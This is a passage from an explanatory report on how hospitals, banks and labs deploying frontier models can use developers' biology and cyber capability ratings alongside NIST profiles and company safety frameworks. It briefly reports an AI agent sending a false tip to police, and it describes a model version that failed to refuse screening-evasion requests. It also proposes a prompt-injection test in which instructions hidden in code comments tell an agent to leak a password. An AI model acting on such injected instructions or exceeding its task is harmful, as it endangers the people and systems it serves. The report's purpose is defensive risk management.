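| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

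Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, even on tasks that few people finished. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

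AI may still have helped, despite the main result. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished them, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that a lack of hands-on skill may not have been the main obstacle it first appeared to be. In the original count for assembling DNA, one of the core tasks, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, but only 12 (21%) succeeded. The participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several DNA fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high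 as 12 out of 29, or 41%.

The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect. Newer trials don't settle this. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI developer Reflection tested whether Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3 did in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial as small and its result as not statistically significant, and no one tested the plans in a laboratory.

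Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. A High label given as a precaution does not prove that the model will be useful in a laboratory.

### Why trained staff are different

These trials deliberately exclude people like the hospital's staff. Active Site turned away anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) studied a model's help with four types of weapons. It screened more than 2,000 registrants by their degrees and coursework to form 527 usable teams of non-experts.

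Trained staff will probably get more out of the same model than novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask more precise questions and recognize wrong answers, while novices may not know what to ask next. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, predicts that specialists will mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, and that people from neighboring fields will use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

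The hospital shouldn't rely too heavily on its staff to catch mistakes, though. A technician is most likely to consult the assistant about an unfamiliar procedure, where they may be closer to a novice than their job title suggests. In the desk-based trial, people using AI also reported much more confidence in their answers than the control group. The hospital would need to test whether its staff catch errors, for instance by putting known mistakes into some of the assistant's answers during a supervised trial.

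Users' training also affects the risk of misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defense. Hospital technicians already have those skills, as well as equipment and a reason to order supplies. Very few of them will want to hurt anyone, so the hospital's assistant is much less likely to be used by an attacker. But a technician who did want to cause harm would face fewer obstacles than the novice in OpenAI's threat model, and might be more capable.

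### Is safety a property of the model?

A rating of the model alone can't establish whether a product is safe if the same answer can be routine for one user and dangerous for another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The text may be identical to that of an honest marketing email, and the harm lies in the link and the sender's intentions, which the model has no information about. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defenses against misuse have to be outside the model.

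A question about growing a bacterium looks the same whether it comes from a hospital technician checking a patient's infection or from someone using that technician's stolen password. The hospital can tell the two apart by checking who logged in, from where, and whether the laboratory has such a sample that day.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also gives evidence that the same model can behave very differently with different safeguards. It describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's current flagship, all with the same underlying model. An early version without the separate biology classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI fixed the early version after SecureBio reported the problem.

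A narrow product still has a general model behind it, which is the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The hospital can instruct the assistant to discuss only approved protocols, but the model still knows about pathogens, and a user who gets around the instruction may be able to draw on that knowledge. The software around the model can also increase the risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that scaffolding can enable help that the model alone would have restricted, and cites a demonstration with AI agents built for biology.

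Both arguments are partly right. The High rating measures ability, which depends largely on the model. Safety also depends on the users, the setting and the controls, which the rating does not cover. The hospital would therefore be wrong either to treat the rating as a verdict on its product's safety or to ignore it because the product is only for protocols.

The protection a narrow product gives depends on how the hospital builds it. If the assistant writes free text, its limits depend on how reliably the model follows instructions and how well the filters around it work. If it can only select passages from the hospital's approved procedures and display them unchanged, a user has almost no way to extract anything else. The second design would also prevent invented steps, though the assistant could still select the wrong procedure. But it would be much less useful to a technician whose test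 has failed for a reason nobody has written down.

### When the safeguards block a technician

The safeguards for a High model can cause problems for the hospital because they withhold the kind of detail it wants its assistant to provide. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI explained that step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting can be risky if misused. For the general public, it therefore trains its models to give high-level explanations on sensitive biology topics, such as virology and genetic engineering, and to leave out the detail that a novice would need. Monitors also block answers that look unsafe.

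The model's safeguards should allow most of the product's questions, such as how to store blood samples. A microbiology laboratory will have more trouble, because its staff grow dangerous organisms from patient samples every day. A blocked answer there could delay a diagnosis, and a deliberately vague one could be worse if the technician doesn't realize something is missing.

Published tests give the hospital little idea of how often this will happen. SecureBio's BioTIER test includes harmless, ambiguous and high-risk prompts, and the best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk ones, according to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. That figure measures how well models stop attackers, so a model that refused every biology question would get a perfect score despite being useless to a hospital.

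The hospital could measure the problem by taking 300 real questions from the past year, removing the patients' details and running the questions through the assistant with all safeguards on. If the safeguards blocked 12, or 4%, 500 questions a day would produce about 20 blocked answers. The hospital should also count blocked answers by department, because even with a 4% average, the blood laboratory could have no trouble while microbiology is constantly interrupted.

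### Vetted access for hospitals and life-science firms

OpenAI loosens its biology restrictions for vetted organizations, much as it does in cybersecurity through its Daybreak tiers. The hospital could apply for one of three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Model | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's mainline models | Biology research, including clinical work and laboratory support |
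| Rosalind Discovery | GPT-Rosalind-5.5, with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than Research | Everyday science, including interpreting protocols and planning experiments |
| Rosalind Research | GPT-6 Rosalind Research and GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research | Frontier biological research |

*Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the model left its preview stage on 11 September 2026 and is now available to eligible organizations worldwide. OpenAI reviews each applicant's mission, intended use, governance and security. An organization approved for Discovery needs a further review to use Research.

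Vetted access shifts some of the protection from the developer to the customer. When OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in June, it trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and did not use automated monitors to block answers in real time. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI still looks for signs of abuse, but its main safeguard is vetting the customer. The model is rated High, like GPT-5.5, but much more of its protection depends on whom the customer lets in.

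OpenAI checks the organization and leaves it much of the supervision of individual employees. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the customer to have insider-risk controls, such as regular access reviews, and to name someone to lead them. The customer must also report suspected misuse or unauthorized access to OpenAI within 24 hours, and cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, so the hospital's laboratories need to be able to work without the assistant.

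The rules for GPT-Rosalind also limit what the hospital can build. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, customers need separate approval to use the model through the API, and they can use it that way only for internal tools. The hospital could therefore give the assistant to its own authorized staff but could not sell it to other hospitals or offer it to patients.

These approvals do not determine how patient data is handled. OpenAI's enterprise arrangements for GPT-Rosalind support the agreements that US health-privacy law requires when an outside company handles patient records. But approval for the model does not automatically turn on zero data retention, and the enterprise protections don't automatically apply to the separate plan for university laboratories. A teaching hospital that got access through its university could easily assume, wrongly, that it had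 those protections. The university plan also excludes the API, so the hospital could not use that plan to build the assistant.

### What the hospital has to establish itself

The hospital can conclude from the High rating that the model, without its safeguards, might give a novice serious help with a weapon. This is a good reason to protect the assistant's passwords, keep logs and decide who will respond to a warning from OpenAI. The hospital doesn't need to repeat the weapons tests, and probably couldn't. If it uses a standard model through the API, it can also rely on OpenAI to run the refusals and monitors, within the limits OpenAI describes.

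The hospital has to produce its own evidence on accuracy. If its senior scientists checked 200 of the assistant's answers and found no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or seven to eight dangerous answers a day if staff ask 500 questions daily. Passing a test of this size would therefore not justify letting staff follow the assistant unchecked. The hospital could require a second person to approve any change to a procedure that affects patients' results, and keep running control samples whose correct values it already knows.

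The deployer also has to trace where patient data goes, test whether one employee can retrieve another's conversations, and give someone the power to turn the assistant off. A laboratory director who sees three unexplained control failures in a week should be able to do so without waiting for OpenAI to decide whether the model is at fault.

Changes in the rating would not show the hospital when to repeat these local checks. If OpenAI raised the model from High to Critical, the hospital should review who has access, but its protocols would be as accurate as before. The hospital would have to repeat its accuracy tests if OpenAI replaced the model, even with another rated High, because the new model could make different mistakes.

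## NIST profiles: guidance organised by use and role

The hospital had to decide for itself how many wrong answers it could accept, because a High rating for biology doesn't cover that. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, publishes guidance for decisions like this one. Most of it builds on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework is voluntary and covers organizations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI, so both a hospital and OpenAI can use it.

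### Four functions, and a limit that each organization sets

The framework divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: the organization sets policies and decides who is responsible for AI risks.
- Map: it describes what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
- Measure: it tests for those risks and tracks them over time.
- Manage: it decides which risks to reduce, accept or avoid, and responds when something goes wrong.

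A profile adapts these functions to a particular technology, sector or use. An employer might write one for software that ranks job applicants, with detailed steps on discrimination and very little on weapons. It could also write one profile of its current practice and another of its target practice, then address the differences between them.

NIST lets each organization set its own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is prepared to bear in pursuit of its goals. A developer's threshold instead fixes one level for every use. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, for example, is the same whether the customer is a game studio or a power company. Under a NIST profile, those two firms should normally have different limits for the same model, because a mistake would cause very different amounts of harm to them and to other people.

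The newest US documents use "super intelligence", or SI, where older ones use "AI". An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to change the term. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which regulates US national banks, defines SI as the technologies previously called AI, together with their promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. The term therefore covers even a bank's simple chatbot and does not indicate how capable a system is.

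### What the documents ask of a deployer

NIST is revising the framework itself. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those edits should have little effect on guidance about weapons or cyberattacks, but a firm that writes its own profile now may have to renumber or rewrite parts of it later.

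The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) is the most direct extension of the framework. NIST released it on 26 July 2024, according to its page *AI Risk Management Framework*. The profile lists twelve risks, three of which are relevant to this topic. The first is easier access to information or design abilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second, information security, covers both AI that helps attackers and attacks on AI systems. The third, value chain and component integration, concerns parts from other suppliers that a firm cannot trace or has not vetted properly.

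AI 600-1 includes an action under which a firm should apply its own risk tolerance to a third party's model and reassess the risks after fine-tuning it. This applies closely to the contract laboratory that fine-tunes gpt-oss. The action has no minimum amount of training compute, so it covers fine-tuning on the laboratory's small dataset, which the EU's one-third rule does not. A developer's rating would be a useful starting point for the reassessment, but a firm can carry out the action without one. NIST doesn't provide a test that the laboratory could use to determine whether its version had become dangerous.

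Another document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, or AI 800-1, is much closer to the developers' own policies. It covers how to anticipate misuse, measure it, protect a model from theft and decide whether to release it. NIST still calls it a draft and describes it as a resource for AI developers. Its second version, from January 2025, covers other firms in the supply chain more fully but still leaves most of the work to the developer. A deployer can contribute most after release, when developers are supposed to collect information about misuse and respond to it. The security start-up would often see a suspicious customer's account history before OpenAI did, so it could report what it found. A developer following the draft needs something like a capability rating, because it cannot manage misuse without first estimating what the model enables.

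Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, also numbered IR 8596, start from another NIST framework, the one for cybersecurity. That framework lists 106 outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of software. For each outcome, the profile suggests AI-related considerations and a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) in three areas:

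- Secure, which means protecting the AI systems an organization uses.
- Defend, which means using AI to protect the organization.
- Thwart, which means resisting attackers who use AI.

An outcome's priority can vary between areas. Setting and updating a risk tolerance, for example, has priority 2 under Secure and Defend but 1 under Thwart, because new AI-enabled attacks may change what an organization can tolerate. A deployer should include AI risks in its formal statement of risk tolerance and revisit it often. The entries on tolerance, inventory and suppliers don't refer to a developer's capability rating, although a deployer with such a rating could complete several of them better.

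The Cyber AI Profile appeared as a preliminary draft in December 2025, and Megas and colleagues warned that it could change significantly. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft that year.

NIST's control overlays are meant to be more practical. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalog of security controls, and adapts them for one kind of system. The planned overlays cover adapting and using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, and using single agents or groups of them. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, records a change of name in October 2026 but no draft newer than a discussion outline from January. That outline covers predictive AI, such as a model that scores transactions for fraud, so firms that build agents on language models have a planned overlay but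 no detailed draft to follow yet.

In the January outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organization has already implemented the catalog's baseline of controls for moderate-impact systems. A deployer effectively has to do this first, which is a lot to ask of a start-up. NIST organizes the overlays by type of use, so a model rated Critical and an unrated model could fall under the same overlay.

None of these documents would much help a water utility decide whether a model rated High is safe to use around its pumps. In April 2026, NIST published a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, which should eventually direct operators to specific practices.

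### A bank and a model rated High for cybersecurity

Suppose a medium-sized US bank builds an agent to find security flaws in the bank's code and draft fixes. The agent is built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High for cybersecurity. The agent can read the code but cannot deploy its fixes.

The bank first needs its own risk tolerance. It might decide that no single mistake by the agent can be allowed to cost more than $5 million or stop payments for more than an hour. The financial limit in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is 200 times as high.

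The High rating means that the bank's agent could do real damage if someone took control of it. It also suggests that attackers elsewhere may be able to find flaws faster, using this model or a similar one, whether or not the bank buys the model. Megas and colleagues note under Thwart that organizations may have to find and fix flaws faster than their older policies require. If the bank used to allow thirty days to fix a serious flaw, it might now allow seven. The rating is arguably more useful for setting that deadline than for judging the agent, since it describes what a capable model could do for a hostile user.

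The bank can turn all this into profile entries:

| Entry | What the bank records or does | What it needs from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The model and its version, the High rating and its date, and the agent's keys, tools and permissions | Notice when the model or its rating changes |
| Supplier information | Contract terms on disclosure and on help after an incident | A summary of the tests, and whether OpenAI showed the capability or could not rule it out |
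| Testing | Attacks on the agent, with the tools and access it will really have | The scaffold and tools OpenAI tested with, and a way to run hostile tests without losing access |
| Incident response | Who can stop the agent, who reads OpenAI's alerts, and how the bank works without the model | A named contact, a response time, and OpenAI's records of the agent's requests |

Megas and colleagues recommend that the inventory list models, APIs, keys, agents and data, along with their connections and permissions. The permissions are probably the most valuable part, because if a programmer later lets the agent deploy its own repairs, the model and the rating stay the same, but the inventory shows the bank that the agent needs a new review. The bank should also record whether it has Daybreak Blue approval, since Sol refuses fewer cybersecurity requests with it.

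The advice on suppliers is to "Require vendors to disclose both model and data scope". Megas and colleagues also want the supplier's training methods and data to be accessible and transparent. The bank is unlikely to get this information for a closed model. OpenAI's system cards will give it much of what it needs on capabilities, but notice of changes and help after an incident depend on the contract. Even the documentation the EU AI Act requires for downstream firms leaves out the results of dangerous-capability tests.

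Bargaining power matters a lot here. Eight large financial institutions helped Anthropic design an alternative to its 30-day logs, while a credit union with forty employees will normally have to accept the standard terms.

The profile recommends due diligence and adversarial tests before a firm adopts another company's AI. The bank could hide instructions in code comments, such as an order to copy a password into a public file, and see whether the agent follows them. If it followed none of 300 such instructions, the true rate at which it follows them could still be about 1%. The bank might accept that rate if a second employee checks every proposed repair. The test doesn't measure what an unrestricted Sol could do, but OpenAI's rating already covers that.

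The incident plan has to cover failures at both the bank and OpenAI. If a thief uses the agent's key, the bank can cancel the key, but OpenAI may hold the best record of what the thief asked. If OpenAI's monitors cut the bank off by mistake, the bank's programmers need another way to check urgent repairs. If the bank runs and staffs its own monitoring, it must also name somebody to investigate the alerts.

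If OpenAI raised the rating to Critical, the bank, like the hospital, should review access but would not have to repeat its own tests. The bank should also reconsider how quickly it fixes flaws.

The OCC's framework for bank examiners suggests classifying a system by its possible consequences, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. Examiners would therefore not classify the bank's code agent by OpenAI's rating. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, the code agent might need fewer controls than an old program that moves money.

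The OCC does not require a bank to define a separate risk appetite for SI. This is consistent with the Cyber AI Profile, in which an organization adds AI risks to its existing risk appetite statement. The OCC (2026) also has a bulletin on model risk management, which covers vendor models but not generative or agentic ones. The newer framework is more relevant to the code agent.

### What small firms cannot measure

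Profiles are much better than thresholds at handling the ordinary failures of a particular product. For example, before Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police, a list of the agent's permissions would probably have shown that it could submit forms to real websites. Profiles also make it clearer who should do what. The bank's entries name an employee who can stop the agent, whereas OpenAI's rating gives nobody at the bank any authority.

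But a firm is free to ignore a profile. NIST says organizations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions from the overlays and the framework's playbook as apply to them. This flexibility makes sense for guidance that has to suit both a restaurant and a power grid, but it also lets a careless firm skip steps it finds expensive and still truthfully say it uses NIST's guidance. A bank has less freedom in practice, because examiners can ask about its vendors, testing and incident plans anyway.

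A small firm that does follow the guidance may be unable to measure the worst risks. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that its product gives a catastrophically dangerous answer less often than some rate *p*. If it runs *n* independent tests and sees no such answer, it needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p

For a rate of 1 in 100, about 300 tests are enough, as in the bank's case. For a rate of 1 in a million, the firm needs 3 million tests, which would cost $300,000 at ten cents each. The firm would also need people who could recognize a dangerous answer about pathogens. The tests would still not show how likely such an answer is to lead to an attack.

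Measuring how much a model helps a novice is harder still, since even Active Site's laboratory trial was too small to give a clear answer. The US government has not finalised its advice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comment on 24 November on a draft about such evaluations. For these risks, nearly every deployer will have to rely on someone else's finding, and the developer's is usually the best available.

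There is also a problem that better measurement wouldn't solve. When a firm chooses its own tolerance, it will naturally think most about its own losses, but most of the victims of a biological attack would have no connection with the firm. Small risks that each firm finds acceptable can also add up. Suppose 10,000 deployers each accept a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is

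1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

Every firm would have stayed within its own limit. The real chances are surely lower for most products, and they aren't independent when thousands of firms share a model and its safeguards. Still, this is a strong reason to set one common limit for catastrophic harm rather than let each deployer choose its own.

NIST has also not finished working out who does what after an incident. More than 400 people attended its meeting on the subject in May 2026. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin on the resulting report, lists future work that includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, and helping developers prepare for incidents. Until NIST clarifies those responsibilities, a bank and its supplier have to agree between themselves who keeps which evidence and who tells whom.

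### Berkeley's attempt to join the two designs

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have worked on both designs. Their Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity publishes a general-purpose AI profile of NIST's framework, mainly for developers of such models. One of its steps under Map is to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, so the profile keeps NIST's structure but adds a limit that a developer should not exceed.

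*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) considers how to set such limits. It starts from a promise that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define the level at which a severe risk, without adequate protection, would be intolerable. Companies could base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, and most chose capabilities.

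Raman and colleagues point out that a capability threshold can contain a risk tolerance without stating it. When OpenAI sets its High threshold at meaningful help for a novice, it implicitly decides that less help is acceptable without the same protections. A deployer is therefore partly choosing between its own risk tolerance and one set by OpenAI.

One alternative is to define thresholds by risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Raman and colleagues cite Koessler and others, who favor this approach. Such thresholds would be closer to a profile, because the users and the setting affect both numbers. But for rare or novel catastrophes, an honest estimate may cover such a wide range that it gives no clear line. Raman and colleagues regard capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend using several kinds of evidence:

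- A developer should compare the model with a suitable base case, to separate a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one.
- It should estimate how likely each harm is at different levels of severity, and add qualitative judgments where numbers are poor.
- It should leave a margin of safety for errors in those estimates and in its safeguards.
- It should set the threshold together with people outside the company.

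They would prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds now to exact ones that arrive after the harm.

Raman and colleagues have a broader idea of intolerable risk than OpenAI. Theirs includes large-scale discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human oversight. The first version of their paper, in November 2024, covered intolerable risks only from malicious use. They widened the scope after workshops with outside experts, partly because they concluded that the most probable insidious harm would come from the combined effect of many AI systems in critical areas.

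The wider definition makes thresholds more relevant to a recruiter or a hospital, but harder for a developer to apply. Raman and colleagues direct their advice mainly at upstream developers and regulators rather than downstream systems, because one large model is usually central to many products. This is sensible for biological weapons, since a bank should not be able to switch off the protections just because it tolerates more risk than OpenAI. The bank can still set its own stricter limits for outages and losses.

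Discrimination is different because much of the evidence exists only after deployment. A developer can test whether a model ranks invented job applicants unfairly, but it cannot see how a recruitment agency uses the ranking or whom the agency rejects. To apply an upstream threshold for this harm, the developer would need figures from thousands of customers that it could add up.

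## Proposals for thresholds and duties suited to downstream firms

Using a developer's threshold requires staff who can test for weapons capabilities, while a firm that follows a NIST profile has to choose its own limit, even if the firm is small. Researchers, cloud companies and smaller developers have proposed arrangements that fall between the two.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

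METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy that a company can copy and complete. METR wrote it for developers whose models are well behind the leaders', and left the limits blank for each company to fill in. The company spends little on testing until cheap tests give it a reason to spend more:

1. The company runs its best model on general benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and programming. METR suggests limits somewhat below the best results of early 2024, and the model has to stay under all of them.
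2. It runs cheap benchmarks of skills related to the dangerous ones, such as work with laboratory protocols or finding flaws in software. METR calls these limits pre-hazard thresholds. On one protocol test, the average expert scored 38.4% and GPT-4o 20%, so a cautious company might set its limit at 10%.
3. It checks that it has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.
4. If the model fails any of these checks, the company starts full tests for dangerous capabilities. It chooses tasks that any model with the dangerous ability should manage, then tries as hard as an attacker would to make its model do them, including by fine-tuning it.
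5. An internal committee and an outside organization review the results. If they can't rule out a dangerous capability, the company adds the protections it requires or halts development and deployment until it can.

The company repeats the full tests at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective compute of the last one it tested. An outside organization audits its compliance every year.

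### What a fine-tuning firm could afford

The contract laboratory that fine-tunes gpt-oss on its failed experiments could follow some of these steps easily.

| Step | What it takes | Could the laboratory do it? |
|---|---|---|
| General and pre-hazard benchmarks | A few thousand questions, at perhaps a few cents each | Yes |
| Check of the training data | Someone who knows what the dataset contains | Yes, and its model would probably fail |
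| Full tests for dangerous capabilities | Hostile fine-tuning, expert graders and possibly a trial with novices | Almost certainly not |
| Outside review and yearly audit | Fees, and an auditor who understands biological risk | Perhaps |
| Halting deployment | A decision by a named person | Yes |

Trials with novices quickly become expensive. Active Site's laboratory trial had 153 participants and 39 sessions, or almost 6,000 person-sessions if everyone attended. At $100 per person per session, paying the participants alone would cost about $600,000.

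Checking the training data is arguably the most useful step for downstream firms. It requires almost no resources and flags the laboratory, which the EU's compute rule misses, while clearing a bank that trains on customer-service conversations.

The general benchmarks are harder to adapt. METR's suggested limits are cautious because the leading models of early 2024 had not reached any major developer's threshold for severe misuse. But almost any model worth fine-tuning today would exceed those limits before the firm changed anything, so even the bank would have to pay for the full tests. Raising the limits to match today's leading models wouldn't help, because OpenAI rates some of those models Critical.

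A comparison with the parent model would suit these firms better. METR allows a version of this, in which a developer can sometimes argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing its general abilities with those of an already evaluated model. The bank could run the cheap tests on gpt-oss before and after fine-tuning. If the scores did not rise, it could rely on OpenAI's finding that even a maliciously fine-tuned version stayed below the High threshold.

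The tests would have to be large enough to detect a change. If both models answer about half of *n* questions correctly, and their results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is roughly

1.96 × √(0.5 ÷ n)

With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so a real gain of 10 points could look like chance. The firm would need about 770 questions to reduce the margin to 5 points. Giving both models the same questions should reduce the margin somewhat further.

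With this change, the template would give a downstream firm a rough capability finding. It would also give the firm some authority to act, because the firm names the person who runs the tests, tells the chief executive when a model exceeds a limit, and commits in advance to halting. The firm would still need help with threat models, since the template provides only short definitions with blanks. Protecting the weights from theft, one of the main safeguards, matters only if fine-tuning has added something dangerous that the public parent model lacks.

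METR's later *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is fuller, but it is written from the perspective of a frontier developer. The older template remains closer to what a downstream firm needs.

### Cohere, G42, Microsoft and Amazon

In its December 2025 comparison of twelve published policies, METR found capability thresholds in all but those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. Four companies that are outside the leading group or host other firms' models show how much of the leaders' approach such firms keep.

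| Company | What it adopts | What it changes or rejects | Does it cover other developers' models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Thresholds for biology and cyberattacks, with stronger safeguards as risk rises | Uses four levels of deployment safeguards and four of security | Its public summary does not specify |
| Cohere | Security for weights, and adversarial testing | Rejects thresholds for catastrophic capabilities | No |
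| Amazon | Thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Has only one level in each area | No |
| Microsoft | High and Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy | Adds Low and Medium levels, and a general screening test | Only after very large fine-tuning by Microsoft |

The framework from G42 (2025), a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, is the closest to those of the leading developers. G42 wrote it with METR and the non-profit SaferAI. Its biology threshold, as METR quotes it, covers a model that enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon. A smaller firm could quickly copy the framework's structure, but it would still need test results to know which level its model had reached.

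Cohere, which sells models to businesses, argues that research on catastrophic capabilities is too immature to support thresholds (Cohere, 2025). Its main example is biology, where it says studies had looked at access to information rather than the whole path to an attack, and had not systematically compared AI with the internet. Cohere concentrates instead on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", such as insecure code or a résumé summary that leads an employer to discriminate.

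Cohere's complaint about biology was reasonable in February 2025. Active Site has since made the comparison with the internet, but the result was unclear. Cohere's argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, because OpenAI's experts watched GPT-6 Astra break into a hardened operating system, which makes this capability observable even by Cohere's standard.

Cohere launches a model when tests show no significant regression from its previous one, rather than using thresholds. A downstream firm could easily adopt this rule. It would stop the bank, for example, from launching a fine-tuned model that refused far fewer harmful requests than the original.

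But a model can become more dangerous without failing such a test. If two versions both answer 2% of dangerous requests but the newer one gives much better answers, the refusal rate is the same, but the harm could be far greater. Small declines in the refusal rate can also add up. If the rate fell by half a percentage point with each new version, each drop might not be significant, but the total after ten versions would be five points. A firm that uses this rule should therefore also compare every version with the original parent.

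Cohere's chief scientist decides whether a model is ready to launch, but when a customer runs the model on its own servers, Cohere cannot see how people use it. Cohere says it works with these customers to make sure they understand that they are responsible for monitoring, and it helps them run additional tests. The customer then has most of the authority and runs most of the safeguards, but has no finding on severe misuse to guide it.

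### What the cloud hosts cover

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft first screens a model with benchmarks of general abilities, including scientific reasoning, tool use and software engineering. It assesses dangerous capabilities in depth only if the model shows frontier-level ability. This resembles METR's template, except that Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. Microsoft therefore has to replace tests as models improve, which keeps the screen up to date.

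Microsoft also screens another developer's model if it fine-tunes that model with more than a third of the compute used to train it originally. This threshold matches the EU's rule for modifiers and has the same weakness. A Microsoft team could fine-tune gpt-oss on the contract laboratory's records without triggering the screen, although Microsoft's general AI governance program would still apply.

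Microsoft's levels also differ from OpenAI's, so a customer using both companies' models shouldn't assume that "High" means the same thing. At Microsoft, a model reaches High if it gives an expert significant help in developing a novel weapon. OpenAI mentions experts and novel threats only at its Critical level, where the threat must be highly dangerous. Microsoft may also compare a model with current tools, including open-weight models, instead of using a fixed baseline like OpenAI's, so the added risk it measures could shrink as open models improve.

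Amazon limits its framework to frontier models "developed by Amazon", but it considers what customers may do to those models and says it trains the models to resist malicious fine-tuning. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards before Amazon releases a model that has reached a threshold. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, Amazon describes itself as both a developer and a deployer of AI, but it applies the thresholds to its own Nova models.

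The framework therefore no longer applies when customers switch from Nova to another company's model on Amazon's Bedrock service. More may soon switch, since Amazon is scaling back the Nova line. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* advises them to compare replacements on output quality, cost, security controls and several other features, but doesn't mention dangerous capabilities. AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* service card recommends that customers assess any AI service on their own content for each use, which is useful for checking accuracy but won't reveal whether a model can help build a weapon.

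Cloud hosts could assess open-weight models more cheaply than their customers could. If a full assessment of Kimi K2.5 cost $1 million and 5,000 customers used the model through one host, the cost would be $200 per customer. The host could also monitor use and withdraw the model from its service. However, it would have to delay new models while it tested them, and customers who didn't want to wait could download the weights elsewhere.

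### Three options for governing modifiers

Voluntary frameworks apply only to firms that adopt them. Williams and colleagues consider what governments in the EU and UK could do about firms that modify other companies' models, excluding firms that use a model unchanged. The group is still large. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 customer organizations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the year's end.

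Governments could regulate modifiers directly. The best argument for this is that nobody else may be able to stop them. If the contract laboratory turned gpt-oss into a dangerous model, OpenAI could not withdraw it, but a regulator with authority over the laboratory could order the laboratory to do so. Even a duty to register would show regulators who is modifying which models. Direct regulation would also give modifiers a legal reason to maintain safeguards. However, it would impose costs on thousands of firms, many of them small, and some might ignore the rules because they thought enforcement was unlikely. Even if the law required the laboratory to test its model, it would still lack the staff to do so well.

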